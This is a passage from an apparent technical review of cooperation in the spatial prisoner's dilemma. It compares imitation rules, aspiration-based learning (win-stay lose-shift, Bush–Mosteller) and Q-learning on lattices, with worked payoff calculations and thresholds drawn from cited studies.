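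Mukherji and colleagues renewed the objection in 1996. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, credit them with showing that noise and imperfect synchronisation each undermine cooperation at high temptation. Noise means that agents occasionally choose an action at random. Imperfect synchronisation undermines cooperation even when only about 15% of agents fall out of step. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1996) responded in the same volume of *Nature* with *Robustness of cooperation*. Izquierdo and colleagues cite this response and the 1994 work for the finding that cooperation is more robust at lower temptation.

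Izquierdo and colleagues tested both positions on an 81-by-81 grid. At b = 1.85, with the original rules, about 32% of agents cooperated. This fell to about 15% when agents chose at random 4% of the time, and to about 3% when they did so 5% of the time. Most of that 3% came from the random choices. Updating agents one at a time, removing self-interaction, or raising P from 0 to 0.1 was also enough on its own to stop cooperation from emerging. But at b = 1.3, with all three of these changes and 5% noise, a run that started with only 25% cooperators still had more than half of its agents cooperating in the long run.

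Hauert compared three copying rules, each with both neighbourhoods and both kinds of timing. Timing made little difference. The copying rule mattered more, and cooperation generally moved closer to its level in a well-mixed population as copying became more random. Under the noisiest rule, where agents copy anyone nearby with a chance proportional to that agent's score, cooperators hardly survived in the prisoner's dilemma. He varied T and S in steps of 0.2, which is too coarse to reveal cooperation confined to a very narrow range of these values.

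Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, report that unconditional imitation is the only rule they found whose results on lattices depend on timing. Huberman and Glance's objection is therefore correct for the case those two tested, but not for copying models in general.

### The Fermi rule

Many later studies use the Fermi rule, which builds mistakes into every decision. An agent with score E₁ picks one neighbour at random, with score E₂, and copies its action with probability

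W = 1 / (1 + exp[(E₁ − E₂)/K]).

K sets the amount of noise. When K is close to zero, the agent copies any neighbour that scored more and none that scored less. When K is very large, the agent copies a neighbour with a probability of about one half, whatever the scores.

With b = 1.2, four neighbours and self-interaction, a lone defector in a field of cooperators scores 4.8 and each cooperator beside it scores 4. If K = 0.5, a cooperator that compares itself with the defector copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8/0.5)), or about 0.83. If the defector compares itself with one of these cooperators, it copies the lower-scoring strategy with probability 0.17. At K = 0.1 the probabilities are about 0.9997 and 0.0003, so mistakes are very rare at this payoff difference.

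Szabó and Tőke applied this rule to the weak game with self-interaction in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998). They updated agents one at a time on grids of up to 1,000 by 1,000 cells. With four neighbours and K = 0.5, defectors died out when the temptation b was below 1.269, both kinds survived between 1.269 and 1.664, and cooperators died out above 1.664. With less noise, at K = 0.1, cooperators survived until b reached 1.847.

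With eight neighbours, cooperators died out before b reached 1.4 at all three noise levels tested, but without noise they survive up to b = 2. Szabó and Tőke were therefore not surprised by Mukherji's result. Above b = 1.8, cooperators depend on advancing along straight lines, and random copying breaks up those lines.

Noise hurts cooperators at high temptation but helps them at low temptation, where it can eliminate defectors. In the noise-free model with four neighbours, small groups of defectors stay in place indefinitely when b is below 4/3, but under the Fermi rule they wander. A lone defector scores well, so a neighbour soon copies it. Each defector then touches only three cooperators and scores 3b, less than the 4 points of a cooperator beside them, and one of the two soon switches to cooperation. If the original defector switches, the group has moved by one cell. Wandering groups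 merge when they meet, and some disappear through mistaken choices. If groups merge and disappear faster than they split, defection dies out.

### What a continuous transition means

As temptation b rises, cooperation falls in sudden steps under unconditional imitation but reaches zero without a jump under the Fermi rule. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations, the cooperation level just below the threshold b* is proportional to (b* − b)^β, where β is close to 0.58, so halving the distance to the threshold reduces cooperation by about a third. The curve becomes steeper as it approaches zero, so a tiny increase in temptation can remove the last few per cent of cooperators.

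This exponent is typical of directed percolation, a class of transitions found in many systems where something, such as an infectious disease, spreads by contact, can die out locally, and cannot return once it has disappeared everywhere. Cooperation behaves the same way under pure copying, because an agent can take it up only from a neighbour. Close to extinction, cooperators live in small clusters that drift, split, merge and vanish. The way their numbers fall then depends on the number of spatial dimensions and not on the details of the game, although those details determine where the threshold lies.

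Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, found the same exponent on the scale T = 1 + r, S = −r. They also note that such thresholds are hard to measure because fluctuations grow and the lattice settles more slowly as temptation nears the threshold. Cooperators on a small grid can therefore die out by chance at a temptation they would survive on a large one. Near the threshold, Hauert and Szabó used grids of up to 1,000 by 1,000 cells and averaged over as many as a million generations.

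### How narrow the cooperative range can be

Szabó and Tőke's high thresholds depend heavily on self-interaction. *Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2019) gives the threshold for the weak game without it, also with four neighbours and K = 0.1. Cooperators die out above T = 1.038, compared with 1.847 when agents also play against themselves.

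| Study | Game | Self-interaction | K | Cooperators die out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Tőke | Weak | Yes | 0.1 | b = 1.847 |
| Szabó and Tőke | Weak | Yes | 0.5 | b = 1.664 |
| Szolnoki and Chen | Weak | No | 0.1 | b = 1.038 |
| Hauert and Szabó | T = 1 + r, S = −r | No | 0.1 | r = 0.021 |

All four rows use a square lattice with four neighbours per agent, the Fermi rule and agents that update one at a time. In the last row, a threshold of r = 0.021 means the benefit of cooperation must be about 48 times its cost. Under unconditional imitation, a two-by-two block of cooperators grows when r is below 1/3, so the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

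Under unconditional imitation, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster keeps cooperating whenever its highest-scoring neighbour is a cooperator deeper inside. Under the Fermi rule, it compares itself with only one neighbour at a time. Copying a cooperator leaves its strategy unchanged, but if the chosen neighbour is a successful defector, it will probably start defecting, even when a cooperator deeper inside scores higher.

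Wang, Perc and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*, tested a rule they call local influence, which restores some of this protection. An agent averages the scores of everyone in its neighbourhood who acts as it does, including itself, and separately averages the scores of those who act differently. It then applies the Fermi formula to the two averages. They compared this rule with ordinary pairwise copying at K = 0.83 on a 100 by 100 grid with four neighbours per cell.

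Here r is cost divided by benefit. Under pairwise copying, cooperators were already near extinction at r = 0.019, where they made up about 19% of agents and lived in fairly large clusters (weighted average size 70). Under local influence, they came equally close to extinction only at about r = 0.221, where they made up 5% of agents and the average cluster had fewer than seven members. Expressed as cost divided by net benefit, these two values of r are about 0.019 and 0.28.

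A five-cell cross of cooperators shows how such small clusters last. The centre scores 4 and each arm scores 1, so an agent on an arm sees cooperators averaging 2.5. The three defectors next to that arm average 5/3 + 4r. With almost no noise, the cross survives if cooperators have the higher average, which requires r below 5/24, or about 0.21. Under pairwise copying, the arms score too little to resist the defectors at any positive r.

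Local influence helps cooperators only under some conditions. At K = 0.83 and small r, it often leaves some defectors alive where pairwise copying removes them all. Under pairwise copying, cooperators tolerate the largest r at an intermediate noise level (K of about 0.3), but under local influence, an intermediate noise level is the worst for them.

The advantage of the lattice over a random graph also depends on the model. With eight partners and unconditional imitation, cooperation was much higher on the lattice at moderate temptation. But Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators did better on a random graph when each agent had four partners and used the Fermi rule.

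### When isolated defectors die out

Defectors may also need to form large connected clusters. *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents* (Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon, 2014) studied about 1,000 agents that drifted at random through continuous space instead of on a lattice. The agents were small discs that could not overlap, and each played the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 1.1 with everyone within a fixed distance. Each agent then picked a random neighbour and, if that neighbour had scored more, copied it with a probability that rose with the difference in score.

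Cooperation first fell from its starting level of one half, and defectors formed a connected network across the whole space. Clusters of cooperators then began to grow again. When the discs were large enough to fill more than about 37% of the area, the network of defectors survived and both kinds of agent coexisted. With smaller discs, the network broke into separate groups and cooperators eventually took over. Isolated groups of defectors died out whatever their size. (The figure of 37% applies to one particular interaction distance.)

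Vainstein and colleagues established this by tracking the clusters, but the payoffs suggest a reason. In the weak game, defectors inside a group earn nothing from each other and only those at its border profit from cooperators, so the interior cannot support the group when the border retreats. Once the group vanishes, defection can return to that area only from a neighbouring group. In a connected network, defectors from elsewhere can spread back into areas where others have lost ground, but an isolated group has no such source of replacements.

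Defectors need a connected network to persist in the mobile model, but not on these lattices. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations at b = 1.222 and K = 0.1, small separate groups of defectors persisted among a large majority of cooperators. Individual groups vanished, but others split and replaced them. Under unconditional imitation, even a lone defector can survive forever.

### Changing behaviour in small steps

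In most copying models, an agent that imitates a defector becomes a full defector at once. Szolnoki and Chen instead gave each agent a probability of cooperating, sorted into 22 classes from never to always. An agent that decided to copy a neighbour moved only one class towards the neighbour's.

At T = 1.2, far above the usual limit of 1.038, these small steps produced a cooperation level of about 0.4. They slowed the spread of both cooperation and defection, but slowed defection more. When agents instead overshot, moving one class beyond the neighbour they copied, the intermediate classes disappeared and defectors took over. The intermediate classes also disappeared when agents copied exactly, so the gain came from the small steps, not from having more behaviours to choose from.

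By the end, all agents belonged to a single class and each cooperated about 40% of the time, so the level of 0.4 does not describe a mixture of cooperator and defector clusters. Gradual copying maintains cooperation here without preserving the clusters that protect it in the original model.

### Mixing copying rules

Agents need not all use the same rule, and an agent may change rules between rounds. Roca and colleagues had each agent use one of two rules at every update. With probability ρ, the agent used the replicator rule, in which it picked a random neighbour and, if that neighbour had scored more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference in their scores. Otherwise it used unconditional imitation.

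With T = 1.1, S = −0.7 and eight neighbours, unconditional imitation and the replicator rule each led to full defection when used alone, but a wide range of mixtures of the two produced almost full cooperation. Under unconditional imitation, a straight edge of cooperators stays fixed, because a cooperator on the edge scores 5 + 3S = 2.9 and the defector opposite scores 3T = 3.3. The replicator rule occasionally makes the edge uneven. At certain bends, a defector scoring 4T = 4.4 then faces a cooperator scoring 6 + 2S = 4.6. If that defector uses unconditional imitation, it switches to cooperation, which exposes its neighbours to the same change, and cooperation spreads along the edge.

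The condition for growth thus changes from T − S < 5/3 to 2T − S < 3. A mixture can extend the cooperative range only when T is below 4/3, where the second condition is looser. Across all prisoner's dilemmas with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0, the average cooperation level was 20% under unconditional imitation, 4% under the replicator rule, and 25% when agents used the replicator rule a tenth of the time.

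In *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) instead gave different agents different rules. They used the weak game on a four-neighbour lattice with simultaneous updating. In a population of only replicator agents, cooperators died out at every temptation tested, but some replicator agents continued to cooperate when they lived among unconditional imitators.

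In a second version, an agent that copied a neighbour's action also adopted that neighbour's copying rule. The rules then competed, and some spread while others died out. The outcome differed from that of the version with fixed rules, so a rule's success in a uniform population does not predict its success in a mixed one. Without a lattice, the competition made no difference to cooperation, because everyone ended up defecting.

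### Findings that survive a change of rule

Clustering can sustain cooperation at low temptation but fails when temptation is high enough. This is the most robust finding, and it holds under unconditional imitation, the Fermi rule and local influence, whether agents update simultaneously or one at a time. Under the replicator rule with four neighbours, however, cooperators die out even at low temptation.

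Most of the numbers from 1992 do not hold under other rules. The steady level of 0.318 depends on synchronised, nearly error-free copying and on self-interaction. Noise smooths the steps at the break points, and Hauert found that even the slightest randomness destroys the small frozen blocks of cooperators that survive at high temptation. In the weak game, the limit of the cooperative range can be 1.85 or 1.04, depending only on whether agents play against themselves.

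## Learning from satisfaction with one's own payoff

Agents that learn from their own payoffs compare each payoff with an aspiration level, instead of with their neighbours' scores as copying agents do. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) show that this difference affects cooperation even without a lattice. In a well-mixed population whose members contribute unequal amounts to a public goods game, rules that compare players' payoffs cannot raise cooperation above a certain ceiling, but rules based on an aspiration level can.

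### Win-stay, lose-shift

The simplest such rule is win-stay, lose-shift. An agent repeats its action if the payoff was above its aspiration level and switches if the payoff was below it. When the aspiration level lies between P and R, game theorists call the rule Pavlov. In a two-player game, a Pavlov player repeats its action after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S.

Fort and Viola (2004), in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, applied this rule to a wrapped square lattice, usually 100 by 100 cells. They set R = 1, P = −1, T = τ and S = −τ, so τ is the ratio of temptation to reward. Each agent adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours, keeps its action if the total is positive and switches if it is negative. Adding 1 to every payoff and then halving it converts these payoffs to the dilemma-strength scale, with r = (τ − 1)/2.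 On that scale the aspiration level is 0.5 per game, halfway between P and R.

Consider a large square block of defectors in a field of cooperators, with four neighbours per agent:

- A defector inside the block meets four defectors and scores −4. It switches to cooperation at any τ.
- A defector on a straight edge meets one cooperator and three defectors and scores τ − 3. It switches if τ is below 3 and stays if τ is above 3.
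- A defector at a corner meets two cooperators and scores 2τ − 2, which is always positive, so it stays.

The cooperators facing a straight edge score 3 − τ. If τ is below 3, they keep cooperating, while the defectors inside the block and along its edges all switch to cooperation at once, leaving only the four at the corners. Each of these now has only cooperators as neighbours, scores 4τ and never switches. If τ is above 3, the edge defectors keep defecting and the cooperators facing them switch, so defection advances outwards. The defectors inside the block switch to cooperation at the same time, but those next to the edge still have defecting neighbours and switch back in the following round.

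With eight neighbours, an inner defector scores −8 and again always switches. A defector on a straight edge has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3τ − 5, so it keeps defecting once τ exceeds 5/3.

An agent's choice depends only on its own action and on how many of its neighbours cooperate. The outcome can therefore change only when τ passes a value at which some total payoff equals zero. The table lists the ranges of τ between these values, the number of cooperating neighbours an agent needs to keep its action, and the cooperation levels that Fort and Viola measured from random starts.

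| Neighbourhood | τ | r | A cooperator stays with at least | A defector stays with at least | Cooperation, simultaneous updating | Cooperation, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.485 | 0.34 |
| Von Neumann | above 3 | above 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.280 | 0.23 |
| Moore | 1 to 5/3 | 0 to 1/3 | 5 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.34 |
| Moore | 5/3 to 3 | 1/3 to 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.436 | 0.30 |
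| Moore | 3 to 7 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.366 | 0.21 |
| Moore | above 7 | above 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.320 | 0.13 |

Higher temptation reduces cooperation here too, but cooperation falls in a few wide steps and never reaches zero. Even at r above 3, about a third of agents cooperate under simultaneous updating. Under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, by contrast, cooperators die out at r = 0.021. However, defectors also persist at the lowest temptation, where copying rules often produce a large majority of cooperators.

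The timing of updates matters because a defector that switches alone in the middle of a block becomes an isolated cooperator. It scores −4τ against its four defecting neighbours and will switch back at its next turn unless enough of them have switched by then. Under simultaneous updating, the defectors in the block switch together, so each has cooperating neighbours.

It is worth asking how much of this cooperation depends on the lattice. Suppose an agent's neighbours were a random sample of the population, with a share c of cooperators and d = 1 − c of defectors. For τ below 3 and four neighbours, the flows in the two directions balance when

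c(6c²d² + 4cd³ + d⁴) = d(4cd³ + d⁴).

The left side is the share of agents about to stop cooperating, and the right side is the share about to start. The solution is c ≈ 0.38, and the same calculation for τ above 3 gives about 0.25. (Fort and Viola's estimates are 0.43 and 0.34, but their equations omit the factors that count the possible arrangements of neighbours, such as the 6 and the 4 here.) When agents update one at a time, the simulated levels are 0.34 and 0.23, slightly below the calculated 0.38 and 0.25, so the lattice gives cooperators no advantage.

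### Thin clusters and checkerboards

The clusters look different from those that form under copying. With four neighbours, simultaneous updating and τ below 3, about 82% of the cells in cooperator clusters and 86% of those in defector clusters lie on the border, so there are almost no compact blocks with a protected interior. Defector clusters are thinner because a defector needs only two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied, while a cooperator needs three. Defectors often form a connected cluster across the whole grid although they make up only about half of the agents. Randomly placed defectors would have to make up about 59% of the agents to form such a cluster.

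Defector clusters also come in all sizes in this range. Their frequency falls as a power of size with an exponent of about −1.79, so clusters ten times as large are roughly 60 times less common. Above τ = 3 the power law disappears, most defector clusters are either single cells or very large, and cooperators form small ladder-shaped groups. Fort and Viola found no power laws at any τ when agents updated one at a time.

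Pereira and Martinez (2009), in *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata*, used the same payoffs for agents arranged along a line, each with z neighbours. They showed that, for any z and with R = 1, the behaviour of an agent with c cooperating neighbours can change only as T crosses (z − c)/c or its inverse. They varied T from 1 to 2 and found no range where defectors took over. A lattice that started with 30% cooperators ended at the same level as one that started with 70%. This is because reversing every action on a lattice reverses the sign of every score, so the agents that would have stayed now switch, and the original and reversed lattices reach the same arrangement one round later. A lattice full of defectors therefore becomes a lattice full of cooperators in a single step if all agents update together.

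The steps in cooperation depend on the payoff scale. In the weak game, with four neighbours and the same aspiration level of 0.5 per game, an agent needs a total payoff above 2 to keep its strategy. For any b between 1 and 2, the usual range, a defector with one cooperating neighbour scores b and switches, while a defector with two scores 2b and stays. Cooperators' scores do not depend on b, so temptation has no effect on cooperation anywhere in this range.

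That result depends on a fixed aspiration level. In *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Amaral, Wardil and colleagues, 2016), each agent aspires to the average payoff of its neighbours, so it uses their payoffs but never copies their actions. The agents play with four neighbours, update one at a time and switch actions with a probability given by a Fermi formula with noise 0.1. In the weak game, cooperation declines smoothly as T rises, mainly around T = 0.6, where the game is not yet a prisoner's dilemma. It levels off near 0.2, whereas under the Fermi rule it vanishes at about T = 1.04.

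Cooperators in this model spread into a pattern resembling a checkerboard instead of forming islands. A lone cooperator among defectors scores 0 while each of its four neighbours scores T, so it switches to defection. The defectors one step further out also score 0, and each has at least one neighbour that scored T, so they switch to cooperation. Cooperation thus jumps two cells at a time, which produces the checkerboard. Amaral and colleagues found that replacing the lattice with a network in which a few agents have very many partners made little difference.

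### The Bush–Mosteller rule

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a payoff barely below the aspiration level has the same effect as a disastrous one. The Bush–Mosteller rule, named after Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, who modelled learning in the 1950s, makes the response gradual. Each agent has a probability p of cooperating. After each round it calculates a stimulus

s = tanh[β(payoff − A)],

where A is the aspiration level and β is its sensitivity to the gap. The function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1. The agent then changes p as follows:

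| Last action | Satisfied (s ≥ 0) | Dissatisfied (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Defected | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

A satisfied agent becomes more likely to repeat its action, and a dissatisfied one becomes less likely to. When β is extremely large, s is either 1 or −1 and the rule becomes win-stay, lose-shift.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with A = 0.5, β = 0.4 and p = 0.5. The agent cooperates, and so do two of its four neighbours. Its average payoff is (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5, so s = tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.38 and p rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69. If none of its neighbours had cooperated, its payoff would have been 0 and p would have fallen to about 0.40. If it had defected with the same two neighbours cooperating, it would have earned 3 and p would have fallen to about 0.12.

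### Conditional cooperation without watching the neighbours

These payoffs and parameter values come from Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*. They put Bush–Mosteller learners on a wrapped 10 by 10 lattice, where each agent had four neighbours. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. Agents began with p = 0.5 and did the opposite of what they intended 20% of the time, so even an agent that always intended to defect cooperated in a fifth of rounds.

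Cooperation fell during roughly the first 20 rounds and then stayed level in runs extended to 100 rounds. Cooperation was more frequent when β was large and A was below about 1. It was also fairly frequent, at about 40%, when A was above 2. At those values of A, defectors with fewer than two cooperating neighbours were dissatisfied, so agents kept switching back and forth.

Ezaki and colleagues were mainly interested in how an agent's behaviour relates to that of its neighbours. Experimenters had found that people on networks tend to cooperate more after more of their neighbours have cooperated, a pattern called conditional cooperation. In the "moody" version, this holds only for people who themselves cooperated in the previous round. Those who defected respond little to their neighbours, or cooperate slightly less when their neighbours cooperate more.

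The learners reproduced both patterns without observing anyone's actions. With A = 0.5, a cooperator is satisfied if at least one neighbour cooperated, and its satisfaction grows with each additional cooperating neighbour. A defector always earns at least 1, so it is satisfied whatever its neighbours do. More cooperating neighbours strengthen its tendency to defect, as the fall from 0.5 to 0.12 in the worked example shows.

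The patterns appeared reliably when A was between 0 and 1, which is between S and P, and β was not too small. At A = 2 they vanished, and an agent with no cooperating neighbours became more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the reverse of what people do. At A = −1 every payoff was satisfactory, so agents hardly reacted to their neighbours. Values of A between P and R, which correspond to the Pavlov strategy, therefore fit the human pattern badly. With the values that fit, agents resemble Grim, a strategy that cooperates until it meets a defector and then defects permanently. But a noisy Grim strategy without learning did not reproduce the patterns.

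The same patterns appeared on random graphs with four partners per agent and in groups of five where everyone played with everyone, so Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the lattice is not needed to explain them. The patterns also persisted when up to half of the agents were unconditional defectors.

The payoffs imply that the aspiration level also affects whether large clusters of defectors last. A defector surrounded by defectors earns P, the payoff for mutual defection. If its aspiration level is above P, it is dissatisfied and the cluster breaks up from within. If the level is below P, as it is in the range that reproduces human behaviour, the defector is satisfied and the inside of the cluster stays intact except where agents make mistakes.

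### Aspirations that adapt

Expectations may themselves depend on experience. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, let the aspiration level drift towards recent payoffs:

new A = (1 − h)A + h × payoff.

The simulations used pairs of players, not a lattice, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Pairs cooperated in a large share of rounds, often within the first 100, when aspirations changed slowly (small h) and the sensitivity β was above roughly 2.7. At that sensitivity, a gap of one point between payoff and aspiration makes the next action almost certain. An earlier version of the model by Macy and Flache, which reacts less strongly, produced much less cooperation. The results held up fairly well when players made mistakes in 10% of rounds.

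Expectations can also adapt too slowly. When h was below about 0.03, the aspiration level did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and the outcome depended on its starting value. In most simulations the level started at 2.25, the mean of the four payoffs. This lies between P and R, so the players behaved like Pavlov from the start and could reach cooperation without mistakes.

*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011) examines pairs of players who begin by defecting and whose aspiration levels are below P, the payoff for mutual defection. They keep defecting because they receive more than they aspire to. Their aspiration levels rise towards P but never pass it, so without mistakes they defect forever.

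A single mistake can get two players out of mutual defection. Tanabe and Masuda used T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. The table shows two players whose aspiration levels have almost reached 2, with h = 0.1. In this simplified example, a dissatisfied player always switches.

| Round | First player | Second player | Payoffs | Aspiration levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake | Defects | 0 and 5 | 1.80 and 2.30 |
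| 2 | Defects | Defects | 2 and 2 | 1.82 and 2.27 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 | 2.14 and 2.04 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2 and 2 | 2.12 and 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 and 4 | 2.31 and 2.23 |

The windfall of 5 in the first round raises the second player's expectations, so a payoff of 2 no longer satisfies it. It tries cooperation in the third round, which gives the first player a windfall. Neither is satisfied with mutual defection in the fourth round, so both switch to cooperation. Their expectations then rise towards R. A later mistake does little harm, because both defect in the next round, are dissatisfied and return to cooperation.

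For this to work, the second player's expectations must still be above P after its own bad payoff in the third round. Tanabe and Masuda derive the condition

(P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − h)².

With their payoffs, h must be below about 0.184. If P and S are fixed, raising T makes the condition easier to meet, because a larger windfall raises expectations further. On the scale T = 1 + r, S = −r, the left side of the condition is r/(1 + r), so a harder dilemma requires expectations to change more slowly. In the weak game the left side is zero, and any h below 1 satisfies the condition. Raising T can therefore help or hinder the escape from mutual defection, depending on how S changes.

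Masuda and Nakamura also varied the ratio of benefit to cost, with β = 3 and mistakes in 2% of rounds. Players cooperated almost all the time only when this ratio was above a threshold, and the threshold changed little for h up to about 0.25. Masuda and Nakamura cite an earlier analysis by Posch and colleagues in which players who adapted very slowly cooperated only if T was not too large.

### Varying the payoffs on a network

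*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) comes closest to testing temptation for Bush–Mosteller learners with fixed neighbours. It places 100 agents on a ring and compares benefits of 2 and 6 at a cost of 1, which correspond to r = 1 and r = 0.2. In one treatment the agents keep the same neighbours, and in the other they change places at random after every round.

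With a benefit of 6 and two neighbours each, agents cooperated more often when they kept the same neighbours. Cooperators were then more likely than defectors to have cooperating neighbours, which indicates clustering. This increase in cooperation shrank as the number of neighbours grew, and with a benefit of 2 it was small at every aspiration level and error rate tried. Clusters can therefore help these learners cooperate, but only when the dilemma is mild and neighbourhoods are small.

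Raising the benefit also changed how payoffs compared with the aspiration level, A. At A = 1, mutual cooperation with a benefit of 2 gives each agent a payoff of 1, which equals the aspiration level and so doesn't reinforce cooperation. With a benefit of 6, the payoff is 5, which exceeds it. Part of the difference between the two cases may therefore come from satisfaction rather than from the strength of the dilemma, although Ezaki and Masuda repeated the comparison for a range of aspiration levels.

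Cooperation also depends on which stimuli an agent responds to. *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning* (2021) compares "local" and "global" players. Zheng and colleagues describe the global players as considering stimuli from the whole neighbourhood. These players sustained cooperation and formed clusters with stronger boundaries, while local players failed to sustain it. Both kinds showed moody conditional cooperation, a pattern seen in humans, so reproducing that pattern does not guarantee that cooperation will last.

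None of these studies varies T alone for Bush–Mosteller learners on a square lattice. Ezaki and colleagues varied A and β but kept the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their formula suggests that T has a weak effect when A is below P. Cooperators' payoffs don't depend on T, and defectors are satisfied whatever its value, so raising T only strengthens the reinforcement of defection. In the worked example, the defector with two cooperating neighbours lowers p from 0.5 to 0.17 at T = 4, to 0.12 at T = 5 and to 0.02 at T = 10. It would take simulations to establish whether such differences add up over many rounds and how they affect clusters.

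## Q-learning on the lattice

A Bush–Mosteller learner responds only to how its latest payoff compares with its aspiration level. A Q-learner also considers the situation its action leads to, so it can learn to accept a low payoff now if better ones tend to follow. It keeps a table of Q-values, one for each action in each situation, or state. Each Q-value is a running estimate that counts both the immediate payoff and later ones.

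The modeller decides what the state contains. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) defines it as the agent's own last action. The table has four entries: the values of cooperating and of defecting after having cooperated, and the same two values after having defected. These agents get information about their neighbours only through their own payoffs. In other models, the state is the number of neighbours that cooperated.

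### One turn of learning

In each turn, an agent goes through five steps:

1. It finds the row of its table for its current state, s.
2. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value in that row.
3. It plays its neighbours and receives a payoff, π.
4. Its state changes to s′. In the simplest version, s′ is the action it has just taken.
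5. It updates the entry for the state and action it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The last term is the highest Q-value in the row for the new state, which is the agent's estimate of how well it can do from there.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience changes the estimate. In each update, the old value keeps 90% of its weight at α = 0.1 and 25% at α = 0.75. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later payoffs count. At γ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.8 if it comes one round later and about 0.33 if it comes five rounds later. A steady payoff of 1 per round is worth 5 in total at γ = 0.8 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

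Exploration sets a minimum rate of cooperation. An agent whose Q-table always favours defection still cooperates in a fraction ε/2 of its turns, because it chooses at random with probability ε and half of those choices are cooperative. At ε = 0.02, the minimum is 1%.

### An agent surrounded by defectors

Take an agent with four defecting neighbours, α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, and suppose that every entry in its table is 1. In the weak game it earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects. The entry for the action it takes becomes

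0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.85

in either case. The agent has learned that its situation is worse than it thought, but not that one action is better than the other.

If S is instead −0.1, as on the dilemma-strength scale with r = 0.1, defecting still earns 0, but cooperating earns −0.1 from each of the four neighbours. The new value of cooperating is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.55.

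| Game | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | New value of cooperating | New value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak game, S = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| S = −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The difference grows over many turns. Suppose a Q-learner in the weak game is surrounded by permanent defectors. It has just defected, and its Q-table lists a value of 2 for defecting again and 1 for cooperating. It defects and earns nothing, so the value of defecting shrinks by 15% each turn, to 1.70, 1.45, 1.23, 1.04 and 0.89. After five turns that value is below 1, so the agent cooperates. Cooperation earns nothing either, so its value shrinks too, and eventually the agent returns to defecting. The agent therefore keeps alternating between the two actions, even if it never explores.

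When S is below P, the alternation stops. The agent may try cooperating a few times while the learned value of cooperating is still high, but each attempt gives a payoff of −0.4, and that value eventually turns negative. The value of defecting shrinks towards zero without going below it, so once the value of cooperating is negative, the agent cooperates only when it explores.

### How much depends on the weak game

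This calculation suggests that some of the cooperation in weak-game studies occurs because P equals S. But Q-learners can also cooperate when S is below P, for at least two other reasons.

One is that their estimates may be wrong. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed Q-learners that play the donation game, in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player a benefit B. When the learners have no information about earlier rounds, defection is always the better reply. They can nevertheless settle into cooperating most of the time, provided that they start with optimistic values and that

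ε < 1 − √(c/B).

The limit is an exploration rate of about 0.70 at r = 0.1 and about 0.29 at r = 1. Most simulations use much lower rates.

The reason is that agents rarely update the value of an action they rarely take. While two learners cooperate, their occasional defections pay well and the value of defecting slowly rises. Once it overtakes the value of cooperating, both defect and earn almost nothing. They now update the value of defecting every round, so it falls quickly, while the value of cooperating stays high because they hardly ever test it. They soon return to cooperation. For two identical learners whose values change together, setting the average change in both values to zero gives a cooperation level m that satisfies

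m(1 − m) = (ε/2)(1 − ε/2)/(1 − c/B).

The left side can't exceed 1/4, which gives the same limit on ε. When the benefit is twice the cost and ε = 0.02, m is about 0.98. Geng and colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium and attribute it to insufficient exploration and biased estimates. On a lattice, agents have different neighbours and histories, so their values won't cross at the same moment, and there is no reason to expect a level as high as 98%.

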